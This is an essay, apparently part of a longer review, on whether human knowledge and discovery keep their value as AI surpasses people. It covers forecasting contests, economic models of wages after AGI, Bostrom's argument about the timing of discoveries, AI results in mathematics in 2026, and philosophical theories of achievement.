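Forecasting offers a more recent comparison. The forecasting site Metaculus puts the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals as a team beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but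 only four did in the summer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on standard questions. He leaves open how well this carries over to less common questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. He also notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

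Human forecasters are still useful after a draw with the bots, because a second opinion helps when it comes from an equally skilled forecaster who makes different errors. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams evidently made different forecasts. It is unclear how long they will stay equal, given how quickly the bots closed the gap. The Metaculus results also show that variety does little good without skill. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did.

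Businesses have also tried combining the two. According to the studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), automated forecasts of retail demand did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while people improved the forecasts in stable conditions over long periods. In a bakery, AI support made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Whether that was a good result depends on what the bakery wanted, which can't be determined from a demand forecast.

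### What reasoning cannot supply

In the original example, the doctor and the AI have the same evidence. Suppose instead that the patient tells only the doctor that he has just returned from a region where one of the illnesses is widespread. If that makes this illness 200 times as likely as the other, it outweighs the factor of 99 from the AI's diagnosis, and she would be right to overrule the AI. It would be even better to tell the AI about the trip and let it reconsider.

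In this case she contributes a fact, and her medical training is useful mainly for noticing that the fact matters. An AI that asked about recent travel would not need her even for that. Private and local information would still be useful alongside superintelligence, because reasoning cannot reveal a fact that has left no trace in the available evidence. But people would increasingly be useful for reporting what they have witnessed rather than for their expertise.

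The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied this argument to AI in late 2023, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, on the site Understanding AI. He pointed out that much valuable knowledge is in people's heads and in private databases, not in any public collection of text. Some of its owners will keep it there because they profit from it or don't trust whoever is asking. Better sensors and records would still give machines access to some of it.

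Even a forecasting AI may depend on this scattered knowledge. ForecastBench supplies the current prediction-market price with some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the site's 527 forecasters, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. If so, the best forecasts on those questions were not much better than the price that traders had reached with their combined knowledge.

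Matuschak, in *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, looks for limits on AI other than its reasoning ability. His examples include designing software and planning a city, where people often work out what they want only by doing the task, and a person's gut reaction to a proposal, which the AI can't perceive unless the person reports it. He contrasts these with translating code from one programming language to another. When he wrote the passage, AI made mistakes in such translations, so its user had to know both languages. He calls this a parochial state of affairs, since the AI had all the information it needed and just wasn't smart enough yet.

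A superintelligence might well predict what people want better than they can themselves, as an old friend sometimes does. It would still need them as a source of evidence about it, and they would need to know enough to recognise the options. (How much citizens would need to know to govern themselves is a larger question.)

Human knowledge also helps people know what to ask. A patient who doesn't realise that his new tablets might be causing his headaches won't ask about the connection, and an AI that only answers questions won't mention it. An AI that volunteers information would. Whether this use of human knowledge survives therefore probably depends more on how people design the AI than on how intelligent it is.

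Asking an AI can also take money and time. In the example, the AI's answer is better than the doctor's by 19 percentage points. If a cure is worth £1,000 and the doctor's opinion is free, it makes sense to pay at most £190 for the AI's answer. A parent whose child is choking needs to know what to do already, because the delay from asking could do more harm than better advice would prevent. A superintelligence could make answers very cheap, but people would still need time to ask and to take in the reply. They would therefore still have good reason to know first aid, their own street and the languages their friends speak, though this wouldn't give many of them a reason to study medicine for six years.

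### What would human expertise earn?

Computing power also costs money, and some economists think this would keep people in work even if machines could do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what would happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He assumes the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

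He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work does not. His possible examples include hospitality, crafts, judging court cases and, he allows, academic economics. He concludes that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and that some supplementary work stays with people. In his model, the amount of any task that gets done is

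human hours + computing used ÷ α

where α is the computing it takes to replace one human hour. Once machines are doing some of a task, an hour of a person's work on it is worth exactly the α units of computing that it saves. If those units could otherwise produce £5 worth of other things, nobody will pay a doctor more than £5 an hour to diagnose patients. In supplementary work that nobody has automated, the wage is lower still, since otherwise it would pay to automate it. Fortune (2026) reports the uncomfortable reason that most jobs would survive in this world: they wouldn't matter enough to be worth a computer's time.

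Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, and on average they end up higher than before AGI. But they stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. He cites estimates that a human brain does up to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually do 10^54. Ten billion brains would then provide one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

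Others find more hope in comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still benefits from having him type, because it frees her time for legal work. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, describes a version of this argument in which AGI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. AGI might still trade with people because its time has other uses.

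Restrepo accepts that the machines' time has other uses, and the wages he predicts depend on it, but he denies that each side must therefore specialise completely. When one trading partner is vastly larger, it makes both goods itself and its costs set the price. This seems right, and it means comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people could find work, but not that their knowledge would pay well.

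Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt several of Restrepo's assumptions in *Discussion*, a published reply to him. They argue that no amount of computing can replace an athlete, because people watch sport for human effort and achievement, and that scarce materials such as rare earths might limit growth whatever computers can do. They also doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

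They also think the transition could be slow. One study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. Later results have weakened their other example. In October 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, was 16%, against a human average of 62%, and they took this as a sign that some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing. Thirteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

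*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions by supposing that machines can never do at least one essential physical task. Human labour then remains necessary however much computing power there is. But this would be a reason to value people's physical work, and would add little to the value of their knowledge.

The stronger economic case for human knowledge is that people need it to check AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as cheaper computing makes machine work nearly free, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to verify it, which depends on human time and experience. Firms will therefore be tempted to use work that nobody has checked. The paper also argues that having one AI check another gives false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. The correlated forecasts that Aitchison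 and colleagues found make this a reasonable worry. Catalini, Hui and Wu add that there may be fewer people able to check, since automation removes the junior jobs in which people used to learn.

Restrepo assumes that machines can do every kind of work, including checking. If checking only means finding errors, he is probably right, since a doctor who is right 80% of the time is a poor judge of an AI that is right 99% of the time. But if people want assurance from someone other than the machines, more computing can't provide it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much reason there is to doubt the machines' aims, and on whether people can check the work at all. Sometimes they can do so with little effort. For example, Lean can check a proof of millions of lines that nobody has read, and the people who rely on the result mainly have to make sure that the theorem proved is the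 one they meant.

### How much does extra intelligence help?

Most of the discussion so far has assumed that a superintelligence would be far more accurate than people. Lee doubts that this holds outside games like chess, where the rules are simple and both players can see the whole board. A chess program can look dozens of moves ahead, but generals and inventors have to try things and see what happens. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials in search of a filament for the light bulb. Lee thinks that such trial and error would slow down a superintelligence too, and that it would need the help of many people, who would want to understand what they were doing and why.

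Lee put this objection to Bostrom, who agreed that it was a challenge but replied that a smarter designer could often avoid the trial and error. If one molecular structure works only when several unknown quantities are just right, a superintelligence can look for another that works whatever their values, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This reply is good where many designs are possible, as is often the case in engineering, but it helps less with finding out whether a drug causes cancer after twenty years.

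Lee also expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks, once it had absorbed what people know. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are evidence against that expectation. They are weaker evidence against his main argument, because in mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check each step without waiting for results from the real world.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more generally that no physically possible computer could work out every consequence of every option, because too many things interact in the real world. Any intelligence therefore has to rely on some sense of what is relevant. That is surely true, but it applies to people at least as much, and a machine can beat them without considering everything, as chess programs do.

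Limits like these make human knowledge more useful only where they bring people's accuracy close to that of machines. Suppose the symptoms and tests available for the two illnesses don't contain enough information for anyone to be right more than 82% of the time. A superintelligence that had only this evidence would be right 82% of the time, and the doctor 80%. Her opinion would still not be a reason to overrule the machine, but a hospital that had no access to it, or didn't trust it, would misdiagnose only two more patients in a hundred by relying on her. The machine might invent a better test, though, and then the gap in accuracy would widen again.

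The same uncertainty affects what is worth learning. *Learning in the Age of AI*, an essay from December 2025, argues that students have a practical reason to learn skills that AI already performs better, such as calculating derivatives, because these lead to advanced skills that AI may never match. The essay concedes that this reason fails if AI eventually matches them all. Its examples of what AI could not yet do included running a business and discovering a new scientific framework, but such a list may be out of date by the time a student who relied on it to choose a degree graduates.

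## What is a discovery worth if a machine would soon have made it?

Researchers risk more than the student does, because a hard problem can take up half a career and a machine might solve it first. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom started from a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". He argued that much of researchers' work would have been worth very little if a machine solved their problems first.

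In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2014) expected Bostrom's remark to infuriate his fellow mathematicians and asked them to keep reading. Bostrom's point was about when people get the winners' theorems, not whether the theorems are important.

### Having the answer sooner

In Bostrom's view, a discovery moves information from a later time to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. This can be much less than the value of the information itself. Suppose a result brings one unit of benefit a year for ever, starting when someone finds it, and people discount future benefits at 3% a year, so that a benefit counts for about 3% less with each year they have to wait. The whole stream is then worth 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33.3 units. But the discoverer adds only the benefit from the years in which the world would otherwise have lacked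 the result. If she is T years ahead of the next finder, her discovery is worth

(1 − e^(−0.03T)) ÷ 0.03

units. For 50 years this comes to 25.9. If a machine would have found the result in two years, it comes to 1.9, although the theorem is the same and was just as hard to prove.

A lower discount rate would hardly help her, because being two years early can never be worth more than two years of benefit. A larger benefit each year would help. If a drug saves 100,000 lives a year, finding it two years early saves 200,000 people. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a slightly earlier solution can be immensely valuable if people use it at once. They may use it to develop further theory, but he thinks the earlier date then matters much only if that further work is itself important and urgent.

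He also compares a discovery with what the same person could have done instead. He suggests that at least some Fields Medals may reward a life spent on the wrong problem, perhaps one chosen mainly because it was famously difficult. This comparison counts less against the discovery if talent doesn't transfer well, since a brilliant number theorist might make a mediocre AI researcher.

Bostrom uses the argument about timing to suggest that today's thinkers could leave some of the eternal questions for now and work on making it more likely that competent successors will exist. Those successors, whether superintelligent machines or people with enhanced minds, would be much better than anyone alive today at fundamental questions in science and philosophy. *Superintelligence 29*, the reading-group guide to the chapter, describes this as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless ones.

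In a footnote, Bostrom denies that he wants everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy. He thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without regard to usefulness. He suggests only that, "at the margin", some of the best minds might want to move to problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference. This advice is milder than his sweeping claim about what discoveries are worth, and one could accept it without accepting the claim.

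### Does the process count?

The arithmetic measures only outcomes. The best objection Häggström could find to Bostrom's argument was that the main value of a mathematical discovery may lie in the process that leads to it, provided an ordinary human does the thinking, with education and caffeine allowed. He rejected this as arbitrary and "anthropochauvinistic", and added that it would never persuade taxpayers. People may well prefer songs and novels by humans, and Häggström finds grandmasters' chess games far more thrilling than those of stronger programs. But hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so funding mathematics for the sake of the process comes close to funding it because mathematicians enjoy it.

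This is a good argument about public money, but it doesn't show that the process is worthless, since many things are worth doing that taxpayers have no reason to fund. It also doesn't settle what the process is worth to the discoverer. A commenter on the post objected that mathematicians are trying to understand mathematical structures, and that theorems are a by-product. Häggström agreed that progress is more than a list of theorems, but asked why it should matter whether unenhanced humans make it.

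One answer is that if the aim is for people to understand something, a machine can help them but can't do the understanding for them. People can then have a result before they understand it. In November 2026 they learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to care less about being first and more about digesting proofs, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Someone who makes a proof intelligible years before anyone else would have done so also makes understanding come sooner. Bostrom's formula therefore applies to her just as it does to the first prover, and it will give her work just as little value if machines soon get better at exposition.

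### Two teams on the same day

Häggström mostly sides with Bostrom, but he noticed a puzzle. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund proved Parisi's well-known conjecture and announced their proof on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different one. Suppose that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing (which Häggström calls plainly false), and that if neither team had found a proof, it would have taken another ten years to get one. If Linusson and Wästlund had not done their work, the world would still have had a proof on the same day, so their work was worth nothing. The same goes for the other team. Yet together the two teams brought the proof forward by ten years, which is worth 8.6 units on the assumptions above.

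It can make sense for two things to be worth more together than apart, as in Häggström's example of a hot dog and a bun. The bun supplies something the hot dog lacks, whereas each paper contained the whole proof.

Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, but nobody would excuse them both. Parfit concluded that we must consider the effects of what people do together as well as the effects of each person's act.

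The puzzle is less troubling once we separate two uses of the arithmetic. If Linusson and Wästlund had known when the other team would finish, they would have had a good reason to work on something else. Zero is the right figure for that decision, but not for deciding how much credit they deserve or whether anyone should have funded work on the conjecture. Economists often divide credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties might have joined. Each team would get half, or 4.3 units.

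The same applies to a person and a machine. Suppose a mathematician finds a result today, a machine would have found it in two years, and other people would have taken 50 years without either of them. She adds 1.9 units to what the machine would have achieved alone, and the machine adds nothing because she found the result first. Together they add 25.9 units, of which the Shapley value assigns 13.9 to her and 12.0 to the machine. So 1.9 is the right number for her to consider when choosing a problem, but it would badly mislead a university that wants to know what she has contributed.

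If we count only what the last contributor added to a discovery, we give too little credit to the people who did the earlier steps. Mathematicians make a similar mistake. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, criticizes the profession for letting success at "resolving the final step in a major open problem" determine who gets to judge what else is important.

AI companies also get little credit under Bostrom's accounting. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) lists both an internal Claude model and an OpenAI system as having solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Each solution added little if the other would have arrived anyway. The race also had drawbacks. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with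 Alpöge, has said they felt pushed to publish before they could rewrite the AI's proofs in a form people could follow.

A more extreme case came on 6 October, when OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with a mathematician's remark that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. The results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis 45 days later. Unless their proof relied on OpenAI's, the benefit of OpenAI's proof was that the world had the weaker result that much sooner. In that case, the joke about the Fields Medal applies to OpenAI's proof at least as well as to any human winner's work.

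### When will anyone need a theorem?

A reader called Bo responded to Bostrom's argument in a comment under Häggström's post, saying that a result's worth depends on the other work connected to it. Google's original method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices that is more than a century old. Google would still have had the theorem in time if mathematicians had found it 50 years later, but not if they had found it 200 years later. Fermat's little theorem was more than three centuries old before it was used in cryptography. Bo asked who could have worked out in advance which of these results could safely have come later.

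Häggström answered that researchers have to choose under uncertainty anyway. They already consider proving the Riemann hypothesis more worthwhile than finding out whether some arbitrary stretch of numbers contains an odd or even number of primes. His answer seems fair. The Google example even supports Bostrom up to a point, since a delay of 50 years would have done no harm.

Finding a result early is worth more when other results depend on it. As a teenager in the 1790s, Gauss saw from tables of primes roughly how often they occur, but nobody proved it until 1896. That proof relied on complex analysis, which Cauchy and Riemann had yet to develop in Gauss's youth. If ten results of equal worth are ready to follow as soon as someone finds an eleventh, then finding the eleventh two years early is worth 21.4 units, compared with 1.9 if nothing depended on it.

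Bo also pointed out that thinking of a new question may have mattered most for Google and for cryptography. Bostrom's arithmetic depends on the date when the next finder would have arrived, which is much harder to estimate for a question nobody has asked. Klainerman makes a similar distinction with an example from algebra. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why with a theory of symmetry that transformed the subject, and mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's proof. A machine that would soon have settled Abel's question might not have come up with Galois's theory.

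A machine might soon have made the discovery. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. *Calabi-Yau at 50* is neutral. It finds no reason in principle why machines could not open up new fields, but notes that AI has yet to raise, without human steering, a major conjecture that is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

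### Was waiting good advice?

With hindsight, Bostrom's advice looks fairly good. Someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2014, the year his book came out, would have been about twelve years ahead of Claude. On the same assumptions as before, that is worth at most 10.1 units out of 33.3, which few people would have guessed about a conjecture from 1859. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project of several years to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In 2026 Claude did it in eleven days. (Buzzard says that Claude took a somewhat different route from his team's, so they still have work to do.)

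*Superintelligence 29* mentions another effect: whoever solves a problem frees the person who would have solved it later to do something else. This used to be a real benefit, because it could spare another mathematician years of work. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. Beating a machine to an answer therefore saves hardly any effort, which also favours waiting.

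This would have been difficult to foresee. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy extrapolated from chess and Go to predict that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, and mathematicians took it as a joke. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, AI scored close to zero in April 2025 and about 90% by the summer of 2026, so even someone who checked every year would have had little warning.

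A machine isn't certain to solve every problem, either. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 it published on, or about 6% of the 4,000. Even a small chance that the machine will fail can greatly increase the value of finding a result now. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a machine would find a result in two years, and that otherwise people would take 50 years. Finding it now is worth 4.3 units, more than twice as much as if the machine were certain to succeed.

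A more serious problem with the advice is that machines became good at mathematics partly because people hadn't waited. Thousands of volunteers, many of them Imperial undergraduates, typed definitions and proofs into Lean, and models now learn to reason partly by having Lean check their work. They also learned from the published literature, and Buckmaster credits two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the ideas behind his and Alpöge's program. If every mathematician had deferred the eternal questions in 2014, the machines of 2026 would probably have been worse at answering them. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who was only talking about the margin, but it means a whole field can't safely take his advice.

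*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, includes a mathematician's warning that if AI settles open conjectures quickly, researchers could miss out on the apprenticeship and failed attempts that used to train them, and their fields could miss out on the tools that people built along the way. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) accepts that the advance of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may become separate goals, and that we should then pursue the first. It still recommends protecting mathematicians who prefer to work without AI, because nobody can be sure that we won't need them. This is sensible, since it would be hard to revive a skill that no living person has.

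*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice that businesses face about when to adopt AI. In its model, expecting better AI later can make waiting more attractive, but what a firm would learn by starting now can outweigh this. The paper also considers a small pilot, which lets the firm learn without committing. A field could do much the same by keeping some people on the eternal questions while others move elsewhere, which is close to what Bostrom's footnote recommends.

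The argument for waiting also applies to the machines. If it hardly matters when someone solves a timeless problem, it hardly matters whether an AI solves it this year. The day after OpenAI's release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) protested that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument has some reason to sympathise, because the early release gained little on problems with no urgent use, and any damage to the way people learn mathematics would be a real loss. OpenAI could reply with Bo's point that nobody knows which results will turn out to be urgent, but that point defends human mathematicians just as well.

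### Better tools for philosophy

People could build AI tools to help them answer the eternal questions, a middle course between answering them now and leaving them to a superintelligence. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, think such tools could matter as much to philosophy as writing did. Some would suggest reading or summarise a debate. Others would map which positions support or undermine one another, or answer as a particular philosopher might. The most ambitious would translate arguments into formal logic and derive their consequences.

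They argue that philosophers with these tools would be better at finding objections, relevant literature and mistakes in their own reasoning, and so would end up with more true views. Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to the progress it can bring, at least insofar as they should be doing philosophy at all. They should therefore put significant effort into developing AI tools and working out how far to trust them.

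Building tools can easily make up for the time it takes. If a philosopher with 30 working years left spends five of them on a tool, it only has to make her 20% more productive for the other 25 to make up for the lost time. If a thousand philosophers use the tool, it only has to make each of them 0.5% more productive to make up for her five years within a single year. Unlike waiting, building tools doesn't require anyone else to stop doing philosophy. Clay and Ontiveros want this work to be on a par with the traditional fields of philosophy, but they don't think those fields should shrink radically.

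But a tool is a discovery too, and if an AI company would have released an equally good one two years later, the philosopher has brought it forward by only two years. Clay and Ontiveros, writing when GPT-4 was new, expected the simpler tools within a decade and thought tools that formalise arguments had a good chance of arriving by 2100. By late 2026, general-purpose models could already suggest reading and summarise debates, and at least in mathematics they could formalise a very long proof in days.

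Clay and Ontiveros reply that tools will be much less useful unless philosophers help make them, because someone has to judge whether one claim supports another and work out when a system's conclusions deserve belief. This is the most convincing part of their case. Lean can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but no program can do the same for an argument about free will, where most of the dispute is about the premises. People who leave such questions to a machine will need a way to tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one, and that part of philosophy has to come before the answers arrive.

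Bostrom would probably agree, since he counts some philosophical problems among the urgent ones. It is hard to say which ones can wait, though. One reader in the *Superintelligence 29* discussion rejected the idea of deferring philosophy, arguing that the hardest questions in Bostrom's book are about what we mean by "value". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people may have to settle matters such as the rights of digital beings much faster than their institutions can deliberate. Whether such beings could suffer has only recently become an urgent question, though it sounds like an eternal one.

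## Does working something out keep its worth when a machine does it better?

Bostrom's arithmetic includes the value of having a result sooner but gives no value to finding it oneself. Suppose a mathematician spends three years proving a theorem that a machine could have proved in an afternoon. The world gains next to nothing from her work, yet many people would say she has done something worth doing. Whether they are right depends on what makes an achievement valuable, which philosophers wrote little about until recently.

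### What an achievement is

In an influential account, summarised in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a product, which the achiever brings about competently. The product doesn't have to be worth anything. Climbing Everest is an achievement even though standing on top is no use to anyone. A passenger who gets there by helicopter has the same product as a climber but hasn't achieved anything, because getting there wasn't difficult. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm.

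The competence requirement for achievement rules out flukes. In a later paper, *Failure*, Bradford imagines a man who has never played golf and swings facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. However hard he was trying, this is not an achievement, because he had no idea what he was doing. Competence in this sense already involves knowledge. Bradford therefore rejects the credit theories' claim that knowledge itself is an achievement, but working something out can still be one.

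People mostly avoid difficulty, but Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation of why it is valuable. Perfectionism holds that what is good for people is exercising characteristically human capacities, and she counts the will as one of these. Doing something difficult takes a lot of effort, which exercises the will, while doing it competently exercises reason. She thinks exercising both in one process is worth more than exercising each separately. A valuable product, such as a cure, makes the achievement better still, but the achievement has value without it.

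Bradford compares two novelists who write equally good books. One has the usual frustrations, and the other loses his wife, his house and his dog along the way. She judges that the second has achieved more. *Art and achievement* (Grant, 2019) discusses the real case of James Boswell, who finished his life of Samuel Johnson after his wife had died and his careers in law and politics had failed. His troubles make the biography a greater achievement but not a better book, so a reader who only wants a good biography has no reason to care about them. Likewise, a patient who only wants to recover has no reason to care whether the drug was hard to find.

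### What a better machine could take away

When a machine finds a result first, a person's own result loses most of the value it would have added. A mathematician's proof still exists, but nobody needs it. That may be a small loss if her theorem had no urgent use anyway. A chemist looking for a cure loses much more, because the main purpose of her work was to save lives.

The machine doesn't make the problem any easier for her. A task can be difficult for a particular person, or difficult in itself, meaning that even the best available reasoner would struggle with it. A better reasoner reduces only the second kind of difficulty, and Bradford's theory uses the first. Hirji (2018) points out in *Not Always Worth the Effort* that, on this theory, a third-grader's solution to a simple equation might be as much of an achievement as a brilliant mathematician's new proof, if they tried equally hard.

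Bradford's theory makes human achievement nearly invulnerable to machines, but it may be too generous. Hirji uses Virginia Woolf's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William goes to school and writes classics. Judith does housework, puts up with ridicule and manages some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith had to try harder, Bradford's theory implies that her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than it would have had if she had faced fewer obstacles and written much better poems. Hirji thinks this is backwards, because those obstacles kept Judith from using her talent. Unlike the struggle to find the right line, the struggle to find a free hour is not intrinsic to writing poetry. Hirji proposes that an achievement must test the limit of one of a person's capacities, not necessarily the will, and that creativity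 may be fully expressed only in a good product.

Hirji's distinction between the two kinds of struggle is useful for thinking about an oracle. A mathematician who could simply ask the oracle for the answer needs some willpower not to. On Bradford's theory, that extra effort seems to make her proof a greater achievement, which can't be right. Only the effort of doing the mathematics should count, and that is as great as it ever was. On Hirji's own theory, the machine doesn't diminish the mathematician's achievement either, because she is testing her own limit.

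Her competence is safe only while she uses it. If she asks the machine for the key step, she becomes somewhat more like the helicopter passenger. Danaher and Nyholm worry that this is happening at work, where automation can leave people minding machines and following orders. They call the result an achievement gap. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) replies that automation can also spread achievements to more people or replace old ones with new ones.

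The only thing the mathematician certainly loses to the machine is being first. Whether that makes her a failure depends on what she was trying to do. In *Failure*, Bradford describes marathon runners with different aims. Frida wants one of the top places, while Georgia wants to beat last year's time. Finishing 564th would be a failure for Frida but might be a triumph for Georgia. Likewise, a mathematician who set out to beat everyone to the theorem fails when the machine publishes, but one who set out to discover why it is true can carry on. On this theory, even Frida's failure can be an achievement because she exercised her will and reason, although Bradford thinks that failing at one's aim is also bad in itself.

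### Lee Sedol's retirement

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee said at the time that he had realised he must study Go more. In 2019 he retired, explaining that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this Sedol's lament and asks whether a good theory of achievement supports it. (Lee may have had other reasons for leaving Korean Go, as Karlan notes.)

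On the most natural interpretation, being the greatest Go player of all time is a distinctive achievement that no human can now attain. Karlan accepts this but thinks the loss is small. Being the best of only five Go players in the universe, all of them bad, would be worth almost nothing. If two superb players played each other repeatedly and one always won narrowly, nearly all the value would be in their games rather than in the ranking. He also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking, since it isn't clear that anything is difficult for it. We don't think less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster.

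Some philosophers would give more weight to how people rank against others. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) explains the value of difficulty in terms of competition. If a theory like that is right, it may matter a lot whether a machine counts as a competitor.

The comparison with the jet is also a little misleading, because sprinters can't learn anything about running from a jet, whereas Go professionals learned from AlphaGo that much of what they believed about the game was mistaken. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, the world number one, who lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017 and concluded that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A player who thought he was finding out how to play Go well therefore has a reason for dismay that Bolt doesn't have.

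Karlan next considers whether AI could make things too easy to count as achievements, for instance by training everybody up to Lee's old standard. He answers that people would then move on to something harder, since few human skills are near their limit. This is convincing for Go, because players train with a machine and then compete without one. It is less convincing for research, since researchers would still have the machine while they work.

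Karlan worries that machines will push people out of an activity altogether. Universities employed molecular biologists who were good at working out the shapes of proteins because other scientists needed to know those shapes. Now that AlphaFold can predict them, people could still learn the old skill for its own sake, but Karlan doubts that scientific institutions would keep paying for it. This seems the most serious of the three worries, and it applies even if the skill is as admirable as before.

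Karlan's view that AlphaGo achieves nothing is controversial. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements* (2023), argues that the program's victory over Lee has every essential feature in Bradford's definition of an achievement, and that the achievement belongs to the program itself. That would be a problem for Bradford, who explains the value of achievements by human capacities. She would have to either deny that AlphaGo's achievement has value, which would mean that achievements aren't valuable simply because they are achievements, or find an explanation of their value that covers machines.

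She could reply that AlphaGo made no effort, but it isn't clear what would count as effort for a program that can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. One could call this a huge amount of work or none at all. In any case, if Lee's play was valuable because it exercised his will and reason, it was valuable whatever AlphaGo achieved.

In *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, Sharadin (2023) thinks people should celebrate what machines achieve. He expects a boom in public value, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded. For example, anyone who has seen a strong new opening move in Go can play it. The value of having exercised one's own abilities can't be shared in this way, because nobody gets the good of having climbed Everest from somebody else's climb. Artificial achievements can therefore add to human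 achievement only if people do something difficult with them.

### Fleming and the alien

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman wrote that he sympathised with Lee and would feel the same if a machine became the best philosopher. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one way to live well, and his heroes were polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. Only one party can be the first to see a place, so discoveries are scarce, and machines might make all the remaining ones. If discovery is valuable in its own right, this could be an irreparable loss.

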